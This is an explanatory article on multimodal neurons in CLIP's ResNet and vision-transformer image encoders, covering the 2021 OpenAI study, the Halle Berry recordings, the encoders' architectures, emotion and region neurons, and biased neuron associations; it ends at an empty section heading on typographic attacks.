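# Multimodal neurons in CLIP's ResNet and vision-transformer image encoders

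## What is a multimodal neuron, and where would one sit in each of CLIP's image encoders?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI announced in January 2021. Each model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a phrase or sentence into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on captioned pictures so that matching pictures and captions get similar vectors.

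Two months later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported that single units inside the image encoder respond to one subject, such as Spider-Man, in photographs, drawings and pictures of the written word. They called such a unit a multimodal neuron, a term from neuroscience. All the image encoders they examined were convolutional networks called ResNets. OpenAI also trained CLIP models that use a vision transformer as the image encoder. It is harder to establish whether these models have multimodal neurons, partly because neurons sit in different places in the two kinds of network.

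### The Halle Berry recordings

The model for the idea is a study of epilepsy patients. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight people whose doctors had implanted electrodes deep in the temporal lobe to find out where their seizures began. In a screening session each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers quickly worked out which pictures had made at least one unit fire, and came back with three to eight different views of each of those subjects. (A "unit" is a source of electrical spikes near the tip of a wire. Sometimes it is one cell, sometimes several that the recording cannot tell apart.)

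One unit in the right hippocampus of one patient fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, photographs of her in costume as Catwoman, a drawing of her, and her written name. It did not fire for other drawings or for pictures of someone else as Catwoman. A face and a written name look nothing alike, so the unit must have responded to the person represented rather than to the appearance of the image.

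Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and only eight of those responded both to a subject and to its written name while ignoring other names. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also declined to conclude that any cell stands for one person alone, because some units fired for two different people. A half-hour session covers a tiny part of what a patient could recognize, and if the researchers could find a picture that worked that quickly, the cell probably responds to others. Likewise, a neuron in an artificial network that responds to Spider-Man in three forms may respond to many other things.

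Based on these recordings, we can define a multimodal neuron as a neuron in the image encoder that responds to one concept in photographs, in drawings and in images of its written name. Many detectors in older networks respond to a concept in photographs. Goh and colleagues give the example of a face detector in Inception v1, an earlier image classifier, which responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn ones or to text. Drawings and written names are harder to detect because drawings lack most of the texture and colour a detector might rely on, and written names also lack the shape.

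"Multimodal" slightly overstates the case here, because all three kinds of stimulus reach the image encoder as pixels and the text encoder plays no part in the tests. The term fits the human cells better. In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) point to later recordings in which such cells also responded to a person's name spoken aloud.

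A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars, is called polysemantic, whereas a multimodal neuron responds to one concept in many forms. One neuron can be both. The term "multimodal neuron" also has a different meaning in research on language models. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) fed image vectors into GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They used the term for the hidden units, such as one for horses, that turn this visual input into related words. Those units are in the network that writes the caption, not in an image encoder, and the study did not use the three tests to select them.

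### Training and scoring

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built CLIP's training set from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing one of 500,000 queries, mostly frequent words and article titles from Wikipedia.

Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. The encoders produce a vector for every image and every text in the batch, and the training program scores how well each image matches each text. That makes more than a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. The program then adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the real pairs and lower all the others, which is why the method is called "contrastive". The model doesn't have to produce the words of a caption. Radford and colleagues first tried caption prediction but gave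 it up because it was slow. Picking the right caption out of a batch still takes a good deal of knowledge, since captions of news and celebrity photographs tend to name the people in them.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

cos(I, T) = (I · T) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

Here I is the image's vector, T is the text's vector, and ‖I‖ is the length of I. The dot product I · T multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The model multiplies the cosine scores by a scale factor, the inverse of a "temperature". It learns this factor in training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. A softmax then turns the scaled scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

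Take a photograph of a dog and three captions, with invented but plausible cosines and a scale factor of 100.

| Caption | Cosine | Scaled score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| A photo of a cat. | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| A photo of a pizza. | 0.20 | 20 | 0.1% |

A difference of 0.03 in the cosine is enough for a confident answer. The percentages also depend on which captions are included, and without the dog caption, the cat caption gets 98%. At the temperature of 0.07 used at the start of training, which is a scale factor of about 14, the cosines for all three captions would give roughly 50%, 32% and 18%.

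This is enough for zero-shot classification. To sort images into categories, one writes a caption for each category (usually "A photo of a …"), runs the captions through the text encoder once, and gives each image the label whose caption vector is closest to the image's vector. The best CLIP model in the paper reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

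### The ResNet encoders

A convolutional network treats an image as a grid. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the grid. Each filter produces one number at every position, and the numbers from one filter together form a channel. A non-linearity called ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. Deeper in the network, the grid gets coarser and the number of channels grows. In their 2021 study, Goh and colleagues concentrated on RN50x4, the mid-sized model, which turns an image 288 pixels wide into a grid of 9 by 9 positions with 2,560 channels. They call each of these channels a neuron, so each neuron has 81 activations per image.

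An ordinary ResNet averages each channel over the grid. Radford and colleagues put attention pooling in place of the average: the network compares every position with the average over all positions, derives a weight from the comparison, and takes a weighted sum. With x_i for the channel values at position i and A_i for that position's weight, Goh and colleagues write the result as

y = W_o W_v (Σ A_i x_i)

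where W_o and W_v are fixed matrices. (The actual layer does this with several sets of weights in parallel.) In RN50x4 the output y has 640 numbers, and it is the image's vector.

This path is so short that, if one ignores where things are in the picture, the similarity score is approximately x · (W t), up to a division by the lengths of the vectors, where x is the list of activations of the 2,560 neurons, t is the text's vector and W is a fixed matrix. Any caption therefore gives a list of weights, W t, with one weight for each neuron. Goh and colleagues call the approximation somewhat extreme. To check it for their work on emotions, they fed the network a blank image, manually increased the activation of a single neuron in the last layer, and saw the score of the matching emotion word rise.

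### The vision transformer encoders

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them the way a language model processes words. In ViT-B/32, the smallest of CLIP's transformers, the patches are 32 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 49 patches. A linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The network also has a class token, which starts out the same for every image. At the end of the network, a normalization and a linear projection turn the class token's state into the image's vector of 512 numbers.

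In between lie twelve layers, each with two steps. With z for the tokens as they enter the layer and LN for layer normalization, which brings a token's numbers to a standard mean and spread,

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

Both steps add their output to the token, and the running sum is called the residual stream. In the attention step, twelve attention heads work in parallel. Each computes how much every token should take from every other token and moves information between them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step handles each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and maps the result back to 768. The layer's neurons are the 3,072 numbers after the GELU. A ViT-B has 12 layers, so it has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons, and with 50 tokens each neuron has 50 activations per image.

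Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets and three vision transformers. They then trained the largest transformer for one more pass through the data, using larger images, which produced a ninth encoder.

| Encoder | Image width (pixels) | Neurons | Length of the image's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 224 | 2,048 in the last layer | 1,024 |
| RN101 | 224 | 2,048 in the last layer | 512 |
| RN50x4 | 288 | 2,560 in the last layer | 640 |
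| RN50x16 | 384 | 3,072 in the last layer | 768 |
| RN50x64 | 448 | 4,096 in the last layer | 1,024 |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 3,072 in each of 12 layers | 512 |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 3,072 in each of 12 layers | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 4,096 in each of 24 layers | 768 |
| ViT-L/14@336px | 336 | 4,096 in each of 24 layers | 768 |

In the ResNet names, x4, x16 and x64 mean that the model uses roughly 4, 16 and 64 times as much compute as RN50. In the transformer names, B and L stand for "base" and "large", and the number after the slash is the width of a patch. The name "CLIP" can refer to different backbones, even in work from the same company in the same season. When Radford and colleagues report a result for "CLIP" without further detail, they mean ViT-L/14@336px, which performed best. Goh and colleagues describe a CLIP model as a ResNet joined to a text transformer.

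### Why the transformer has no matching address

Each neuron in a ResNet's last layer is a channel that a non-linearity acts on separately, and only the pooling lies between that channel and the output. In the transformer, these two properties belong to different units.

Only channels that come after a non-linearity are counted as neurons, because without one, nothing in the network's design ties a concept to a particular coordinate. Suppose one component adds (3, 1) to a residual stream with two coordinates, and a later component takes the dot product of the stream with (2, 1). The result is 7. If we rotate everything by a quarter turn, the first component adds (−1, 3), the later one uses (−1, 2), and the result is still 7, although each coordinate now holds something different. With a ReLU between the two components, the rotation does change the result, because the ReLU leaves (3, 1) unchanged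 but turns (−1, 3) into (0, 3), which lowers the result to 6.

The final state of the class token is as close to the output as a ResNet's last channels are, but its 768 numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, so the argument from rotation gives no reason to expect a Spider-Man coordinate among them. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that some coordinates do stand out in trained transformers, contrary to what the architecture suggests. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Radford and colleagues used Adam to train CLIP, so a similar effect in its encoders would not be surprising, but a coordinate can stand out without representing anything meaningful.

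The hidden units of the MLP layers do have their own non-linearity, but they occupy every layer, and each adds a vector of 768 numbers (in a ViT-B) to the residual stream alongside every other component's contribution. The closest equivalent to the ResNet's last channels would be the hidden units of the last MLP layer at the class token, since only a matrix, a normalization and the projection separate them from the output. However, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) notes, citing earlier measurements, that the direct contribution of MLP layers to the output hardly varies from image to image. Neurons affect the output mainly through later attention heads. A unit in the last layer might still pass all three tests, but it would have little direct effect on how CLIP classifies the picture.

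Anyone looking for a Spider-Man neuron in a vision transformer has to decide which layers to search and how to reduce a neuron's 50 activations to one number, such as the class token's activation, the largest or the average. A ResNet neuron also has many activations per image, but the ResNet's pooling layer provides a natural way to combine them.

### Tools for finding neurons

An encoder can represent a concept without having a single neuron for it. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the 2021 study, reports that the model can often recognize photographs from San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. A search can also fail to find a neuron because the method was wrong for the network. For the transformers, there are therefore three separate questions: whether the encoder represents a concept, whether a single neuron does, and whether the tools could have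 detected such a neuron.

A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's activations, tests what the encoder as a whole represents. Radford and colleagues, for example, rendered sentences from film reviews as images and trained a probe to tell favourable from unfavourable ones. On ViT-L/14@336px it was right 80.5% of the time, about as accurate as a simple method that gets the text itself. This transformer's output clearly carries some of the meaning of written words. But a probe uses all the activations at once, so it can succeed even if the encoder has no neuron for any of those words.

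Researchers usually start studying a single neuron with dataset examples, the real images in a large collection that activate it most strongly. These examples depend on what the collection contains, so a collection without drawings cannot show that a neuron responds to drawings. Feature visualization needs no collection. A program adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation as far as possible. Goh and colleagues warn that if a neuron responds to very different things, the resulting picture may be a nonsensical blend or may show only one of them.

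Both methods show what activates a neuron, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. Mean ablation tests this by replacing a component's contribution with its average over many images and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. A small loss is hard to interpret because many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept and, as Gandelsman and colleagues observe, the others can compensate for the missing one.

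## What did the 2021 study find in CLIP's ResNet encoders?

Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov, two of the OpenAI researchers, came across the Spider-Man neuron while looking through dataset examples from a CLIP ResNet. The neuron, unit 244 in the last layer of RN50x4, responds to people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character and pictures of the word "spider". It also responds to real spiders, spider-themed icons, Peter Parker (the character's secret identity) and other heroes and villains from the films and comics.

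So the neuron responds to photographs, drawings and writing, but its subject is somewhat broader than one character. Goh and colleagues give the example of the word "spider", which is the name of the animal as well as part of the hero's name. Many of the study's labels, including "Spider-Man", are convenient names for clusters of related things.

### How the researchers examined a neuron

Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models, mainly RN50x4. Each of these layers has thousands of neurons, so the first pass had to be quick. For each neuron, they looked at a feature visualization, dataset examples and a list of English words. To make the list, a program drew dictionary words as pictures, fed them to the image encoder and ranked the words by how strongly they activated the neuron. These pictures contain only writing, so if a neuron that responds to smiles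 also responds to a picture of the word "joy", the second response can't come from a face.

All of these methods show a neuron at its most active, but its weaker responses can be quite different. For example, one neuron in RN50x4 responds to East Africa. That label is approximate, because the word that activates the neuron most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. Its strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium-strength activations, which are far more common, come mostly from images of people of African descent.

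To see the whole range, the researchers studied a few neurons more slowly:

1. They divided the range of activations, from the most negative to the most positive, into intervals of equal width.
2. They searched a large set of images, drawn from the same source as CLIP's training data, until they had a fixed number for each interval. The extreme intervals are so rarely occupied that this took millions of images.
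3. A person sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron.
4. They plotted the share of each category at each level of activation.

Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for these plots without seeing the neuron's activations, which kept him from reading what he hoped to find into the top images. The categories were still not neutral, because he chose them with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind.

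The plots show how often images that strongly activate a neuron match its label. They show much less about how often the neuron fails to respond to its subject. Most images leave a given neuron close to zero, and pictures of any one politician are rare. Even if a politician's neuron failed to respond to half of those pictures, the missed ones would be a tiny fraction of the images near zero and would hardly show up in the plot.

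### How many of the neurons make sense?

Most of the published examples are neurons that the researchers picked because they were interesting. To find out how typical these were, Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 neurons. They judged 38 (76%) to be interpretable and nine (18%) to be polysemantic but with interpretable facets. They could not yet make sense of the other three (6%).

They give a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the first group. With a sample of 50, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, and the interval extends roughly twice that far in each direction. In RN50x4, which has 2,560 neurons, that would mean roughly 1,640 to 2,250 interpretable neurons.

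The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the judgement involved in labelling. The article gives no criterion for "interpretable" and no measure of agreement between labellers. A person who has several kinds of evidence for each neuron and can choose any label can usually find some theme, so I would expect a stricter procedure to give a lower figure.

The census also doesn't count multimodal neurons. A neuron that detects the ending "-ing" is interpretable, but it responds only to writing, so it isn't multimodal. The 2021 study gives no number for neurons that respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and writing. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) reported Goh's claim that a majority of CLIP's neurons show evidence of multimodality, which goes further than the study's published figures.

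The range of subjects is wide. The researchers arranged a selection of neurons by hand into fifteen families and a separate group of polysemantic ones. Some of the families are:

| Family | Examples of what activates its neurons |
|---|---|
| Person | Donald Trump, Jesus Christ |
| Region | Australia, the US West Coast |
| Emotion | Happiness, surprise |
| Holiday | A holiday's name, decorations and customs |
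| Art style | A way of drawing, rendering or photographing something |
| Counting | Several copies of the same person or thing |
| Time | A season, a month, a year or a whole era |
| Typographic | A string of letters such as "-ing" |

OpenAI published feature visualizations and dataset examples for every RN50x4 neuron in Microscope, an online catalogue, and released the weights of RN50x4 and RN101. Readers could therefore examine neurons other than those selected for the paper.

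### People

Donald Trump is the one person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 images that activated this neuron to different degrees and sorted them by hand. The unit of measurement was the neuron's standard deviation over the dataset, counted from zero. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images had to do with Trump. (In a normal distribution a value of 30 would never occur, but the activations of these neurons have much thicker tails.)

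The images included photographs, caricatures, and effigies in many materials. The neuron also responds to political slogans and symbols, such as "Make America Great Again" hats, so the category "had to do with Trump" includes much more than his face.

In a second experiment, the researchers chose eleven public figures and measured the neuron's response to each. They searched Google Images for each person "giving a speech at a microphone", removed photographs without a clear view of the face, and took the neuron's median response. Using the same kind of scene for everyone reduces the chance that the neuron is merely responding to podiums or flags. Trump produced the highest median response. Mike Pence, his vice president, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser, also activated the neuron, but more weakly. Goh and colleagues compare the neuron's responses to a landscape of associations in which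 Trump is only the tallest peak.

Images of some rappers, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags produced negative activations in the neuron. The researchers were surprised to see this for images about black and gay rights, but their set had only four such images, so they searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten pictures for each without first looking at the activations. These pictures produced activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. Clear symbols, such as rainbow flags or photographs of King, were consistently at least four standard deviations below zero, while a picture of several black teenagers with raised fists was only about two and a half below.

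These negative values are taken just before the ReLU, which sets them all to zero. The pooling layer therefore receives the same value from this neuron for a photograph of King as for a picture that leaves the neuron exactly at zero. The negative values show what the network has learned to treat as evidence that an image isn't about Trump, but they can't lower the score of a caption about him.

Goh and colleagues stress that CLIP uses combinations of neurons, often with related subjects, rather than a dedicated neuron to represent the vast majority of the people it can recognize. For example, the Trump neuron responds more weakly to Pence than to Trump, but it still helps to represent Pence. The researchers found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her.

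Which people have their own neuron varies from model to model. It seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly the public reacts to them. OpenAI collected CLIP's data in 2019, and the researchers suggest that data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well. Nobody trained a model on the earlier data to check, but the guess fits the neurons they found.

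### Regions

Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, and to a region's architecture, clothing, wildlife, public figures and most common ethnicity. Many respond to the right part of a world map even when it has no labels. The regions range from the northern hemisphere to the US West Coast. To count these neurons, the researchers looked at the five words that activated each neuron most. For 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5%, all five were explicitly geographic. This method misses a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey", so they estimated the real share at about 4%, or as much as 8% under a looser definition. Every model had an Australia neuron, but not every model had one for the United Kingdom, which sometimes shared a neuron with the rest of Europe. RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa, fewer than it has for many smaller parts of the West.

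### Emotions

CLIP's ResNets have dozens of neurons for emotions. One, which the researchers call the happiness neuron, responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". The surprise neuron responds even when most of a face is hidden, and also to "OMG!" and "WTF". Emotion neurons can respond to body language, drawings and the faces of animals. A few respond to settings. The "creative" neuron, for example, fires for art studios. Others are much more literal, such as one that responds mainly to pouting selfies and peace signs.

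A neuron can also help represent an emotion even if it responds mostly to something else. For example, one that responds mostly to prisons contributes to "persecuted", and one that responds mostly to question marks contributes to "curious".

Goh and colleagues used the slower procedure to examine one neuron in this family, which they call the mental illness neuron. It responds to words for painful states ("depression", "anxiety", "lonely"), words from psychiatric treatment ("therapy", "disorder") and insults such as "psycho". It responds more weakly to drugs and to sad or stressed faces. In the blind labelling, all of the images that activated it most strongly fell into categories of negative mental states. Many of the images with negative activations showed pets, travel or sport.

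The neuron responds most strongly to writing. The faces that activate it look sad or tense, which is not a sign of illness, so its activation doesn't show that the person in a photograph is ill. The researchers likewise note that all the emotion neurons respond to cues that people associate with an emotion, and that facial expressions are an unreliable guide to what someone feels.

### From neurons to captions

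A linear probe for ImageNet gave one sign that the last layer's neurons are useful individually. The researchers limited the probe to an average of three neurons per category. Its top five guesses still included the right answer for 56.4% of the images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among a thousand categories. Many of the neurons it used covered a group of categories. For instance, a bird neuron counted as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and jays.

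Zero-shot classification involves no probe, so here the link between neurons and captions has to come from CLIP's own weights, through the approximation x · (W t). To derive it, suppose that the neurons have the same activations x at every position. The pooling weights always add up to 1, so the weighted sum of the activations is simply x, and the pooling layer's two matrices turn it into y = W_o W_v x. The dot product of y with the caption's vector t is then x · (W t), where W is the transpose of W_o W_v. If we write w_n for the row of W that belongs to neuron n and x_n for the neuron's activation, this becomes a sum over neurons:

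y · t = Σ x_n (w_n · t)

Each neuron adds its activation times a weight to the caption's dot product with y. The weight is the dot product of the neuron's row with the caption's vector. The real layer also adds a constant vector to y, which changes a given caption's dot product by the same amount for every image.

Goh and colleagues call this the bilinear form, because it is linear in both the image's neurons and the caption's vector. It shows which neurons count for or against a given caption, and it can also be used to search for the text that gives a particular neuron the largest weight. The researchers did this search by hill climbing, changing a text in small steps and keeping the changes that helped. The resulting texts are barely English but often relevant. For the prison neuron, one of the texts was "mason correctional corrections", and for the sleepy neuron, one began "falling asleep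 stoned". The researchers say they picked the emotion examples from a set of 28.

### How good is the approximation?

Real photographs don't look the same everywhere, so the assumption behind the formula is false for nearly every image. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, worked out what happens without it. The pooling layer has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights over the positions. Apart from constant terms, the image's vector is exactly

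y = Σ_n Σ_h (Σ_i a_i^h x_i^n) w_{n,h}

Here x_i^n is the activation of neuron n at position i, a_i^h is the weight that head h gives to that position, and w_{n,h} is a fixed vector for each neuron-head pair. The bracketed term is a single number, so each pair can only add a scaled copy of w_{n,h}.

The direction of a neuron's total contribution can vary between images, whereas the bilinear form allows each neuron only one direction. In a photograph with a butterfly in one corner, a head that gives that corner a large weight passes on much of the butterfly neuron's activation, and a head that concentrates on the centre passes on little. If the butterfly moves, these proportions change, and so does the direction of the neuron's total contribution.

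Bu and Gandelsman measured how much this matters in RN50x16, whose pooling layer has 48 heads. They replaced each neuron's contribution with its best approximation along a few directions, then tested zero-shot classification on ImageNet. They repeated the test on RN50x64.

| What replaces each contribution | RN50x16 accuracy | RN50x64 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
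| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |

Using one direction per neuron lowers the score by about three or four points. So a neuron in the last layer pushes the image's vector in one direction to a decent first approximation, but some of its effect depends on where its subject is in the image. The test also favors this approximation slightly more than the 2021 formula would, because Bu and Gandelsman fitted the directions to images instead of taking them from the matrix. They did not test RN50x4, though it has the same kind of pooling layer.

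Separating the heads sometimes divides a neuron's subject into narrower ones. In RN50x16, neuron 624 contributes most to pictures of butterflies, while its path through head 21 contributes most to pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. Some of these paths are still polysemantic, and words can describe them poorly. When Bu and Gandelsman used a program to describe neurons with English words, it gave the butterfly neuron "wings" and "butterfly", which fit, but it gave "smileys", "masterpieces" and "affiliated" to a neuron whose top images show people.

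### Jealousy as success plus grumpiness

CLIP can match pictures to quite obscure emotion words, even though it has far fewer emotion neurons than English has words for emotions. Goh and colleagues used the bilinear form to find out how. They took emotion words from a psychologist's "feeling wheel" and put each one into sentences such as "i am feeling jealous". For every sentence they computed W t, the list of weights on the 2,560 neurons. They then ran a sparse logistic regression, which looks for a small set of neurons whose weights best distinguish the sentences for one emotion from the rest. Finally, they checked the results by hand and removed neurons that respond to pairs of letters or words.

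The study expressed "jealous" as the sum of a success neuron and a grumpiness neuron. An invented example helps show how such a sum can pick out a third emotion. The caption "jealous" has a weight of 1 on each neuron, "successful" has a weight of 1.5 on the success neuron alone, and "grumpy" has a weight of 1.5 on the grumpiness neuron alone.

| Picture | Success neuron | Grumpy neuron | "Successful" | "Grumpy" | "Jealous" |
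|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smiling winner | 4 | 0 | **6** | 0 | 4 |
| A scowling commuter | 0 | 4 | 0 | **6** | 4 |
| A scowling runner-up beside the trophy | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | **6** |

The caption "jealous" scores highest only when both neurons are active, although neither responds to jealousy itself. Other words also combine neurons. "Bored" is relaxed plus grumpy, "surprised" is celebration plus shock, and "intimate" is a soft smile plus a heart minus sickness. Some combinations include neurons for objects or periods, such as a lightning neuron in "powerful" and a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012 in "embarrassed".

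Goh and colleagues checked each published sum by raising its top neuron on a blank image. For "jealous", this shows that one of the two neurons favours the word, but it doesn't test the combination. A blank image is also an easy case because it looks the same everywhere, so it nearly satisfies the formula's assumption.

The sums also provide less information about pictures than they may seem to, because Goh and colleagues derived them using only sentences and the image encoder's last matrices. They show which neurons would count as evidence for the caption "jealous", but not whether photographs of jealous people activate the success neuron. Cleaning the sums by hand and favoring short lists also makes them look tidier than the full set of 2,560 weights.

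I have the same reservation about the researchers' "atlas" of emotions, which may reflect the text encoder more than the neurons. They factored all the weight lists into a few common components. With two components, they got roughly the axes that psychologists use, pleasant to unpleasant and calm to excited. With seven, they got nearly the standard list of happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry, but with a group of affection words in place of disgust. The result is attractive, but W t is just a linear transformation of the text's vector, so any order among the emotion words in the text encoder would carry over.

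Some of the associations between emotions and neurons are disturbing. The weights for "accepted" included an LGBT neuron, those for "confident" a neuron for overweight people, and those for "pressured" a neuron for Asian culture. If someone used CLIP to label the emotions in photographs, a person's ethnicity or body weight could change the label.

### Written words

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read. The most surprising property of its multimodal neurons is that they respond to written words. This also makes CLIP vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which the model identifies an object by the label attached to it instead of by the object itself.

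To see how much meaning the image encoder gets from writing, the researchers built "image-based word embeddings". They drew a word as a picture, recorded the activations and subtracted the average over pictures of 10,000 English words. Without the subtraction, the activations for "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because of features that all the pictures share, such as black text on a white background.

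After the subtraction, words with related meanings tend to be close together, but so do words that look alike:

| Word | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| France | French, Francis, Paris, Pairs, Notre |
| Jesus | Christ, God, Bible, Praise, Gospel |
| xbox | Gaming, Nintendo, Playstation, Box, Lightbox |

"Paris" is close to "France" because of its meaning. "Pairs" is presumably a neighbour because it looks like "Paris", and "Lightbox" because it ends like "xbox". In an older set of embeddings made from text alone, the neighbours of "France" were Austria, Belgium, Germany and other countries, with no lookalikes.

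Some neurons in the last layer do respond to spelling. The "-ing" detector's activation depends roughly on the Levenshtein distance between the written string and "-ing", which is the number of letters one has to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. The detector works for different font sizes and for rotated text. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help with words the model can't fully read, much as a child spells out an unfamiliar word. If one leaves these neurons out, some word-embedding arithmetic also works on pictures of words. For example, "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" gives "Queen". The researchers report that this works in some cases but don't say how many.

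Although OpenAI filtered the training data to keep English text, some neurons respond to other languages. One neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to "Congratulations" and its Indonesian equivalent "Selamat". Chinese or Arabic writing activates the neurons for the corresponding regions, but the researchers found no case in which a word in a non-Latin script activated a neuron for its meaning. They don't know whether this difference arises because more non-English text in the Latin alphabet got through the filter or because a model that has learned English needs very little data to learn French.

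RN50x4 has a yellow neuron that responds to the colour and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, looked for such neurons throughout a CLIP ResNet, whereas Goh and colleagues had studied only the last layer. To vary word and colour separately, they used a program to make 495,000 pictures of colour names, each written in a different colour from the one it names, on a background of a third colour. For every neuron, they took the pictures that activated it most and calculated what share of the total activation came from each colour name, font colour and background colour. They counted a neuron as multimodal if it favoured the same colour in all three.

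Arias and colleagues found many neurons that respond to text, especially in the deepest layers, and a smaller number of multimodal colour neurons. The colour neurons were in shallower layers, which makes some sense for such a simple property. But a neuron in a shallow layer covers only a small patch of the picture, so one that responds to the word "red" could be responding to part of its lettering. The pictures also contained no objects or drawings, so this is a narrower kind of multimodality than the Spider-Man neuron's. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP's image encoder from scratch, so Arias and colleagues are wrong to attribute their results to earlier training on ImageNet. That error doesn't affect the neuron count.

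### Neurons with more than one subject

Nine of the 50 neurons in the census were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. It isn't always obvious whether two things that activate a neuron are unrelated or share something that people overlook, so Goh and colleagues usually use feature visualization to decide. For example, the visualization of an Inception v1 neuron that responds to cars and cat heads showed a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as the chrome and corners of a car. They concluded that the neuron responds to both, rather than to round, shiny shapes that headlights and eyes have in common.

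Many polysemantic neurons in CLIP respond to subjects with a suspicious connection. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The researchers call these neurons "conjoined" because their subjects overlap in one superficial respect, here the spelling, but otherwise differ. Perhaps the model could not distinguish the words early in training and the neuron kept both meanings. Combining subjects this way may also let the model fit more of them into a limited number of neurons. Goh and colleagues have not ruled out coincidence, since two subjects can resemble each other in so many ways that some matches are bound to occur.

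It isn't always clear where an association ends and a second subject begins. For example, spiders activate the Spider-Man neuron, but judging by name alone, they are as closely related to him as the Philippines is to Philip. Other pairings reflect prejudice in the training data. OpenAI lists a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The word pictures show the same kind of link without relying on any single neuron. After the average is subtracted, the closest word to "Terrorist" that doesn't contain "terror" is "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

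Because of these associations, Goh and colleagues are wary of the term "concept neuron", which they think would encourage people to read too much into the units. They also reject the comparison with the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They prefer to see the neurons as a visual version of the topic features in word embeddings, which are active for anything that tends to come up in the same context. This view would explain why a neuron for Barack Obama responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and why one for mornings responds to breakfast. Some researchers use less cautious wording, such as Choksi and colleagues, who compare the units to the "concept cells" of the human brain and write of concept cells in artificial networks.

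I think the term "topic" fits the evidence better. It also makes the division into neurons look less natural, since topics have no sharp edges and people can divide them in many ways. Goh and colleagues report that single neurons seemed easier to interpret than random directions in activation space, but they call this a qualitative impression and give no measurement. They also found that the neurons' topics don't always account for what the model can recognize. They couldn't find a San Francisco neuron, and the model did not seem to represent the city by combining simpler parts such as "California" and "city", as it combines success and grumpiness to represent "jealous". The researchers suspect that the information lies along a direction that involves many neurons, or in a more complicated structure.

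## Does written text mislead both backbones?

Written text misleads both backbones. When researchers photographed objects next to handwritten notes, OpenAI's ResNets and vision transformers both tended to match the picture with the word on the note rather than with the object. It is harder to tell what this implies about single neurons in the transformers, because writing could also mislead an encoder without multimodal neurons.

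### The 2021 attacks

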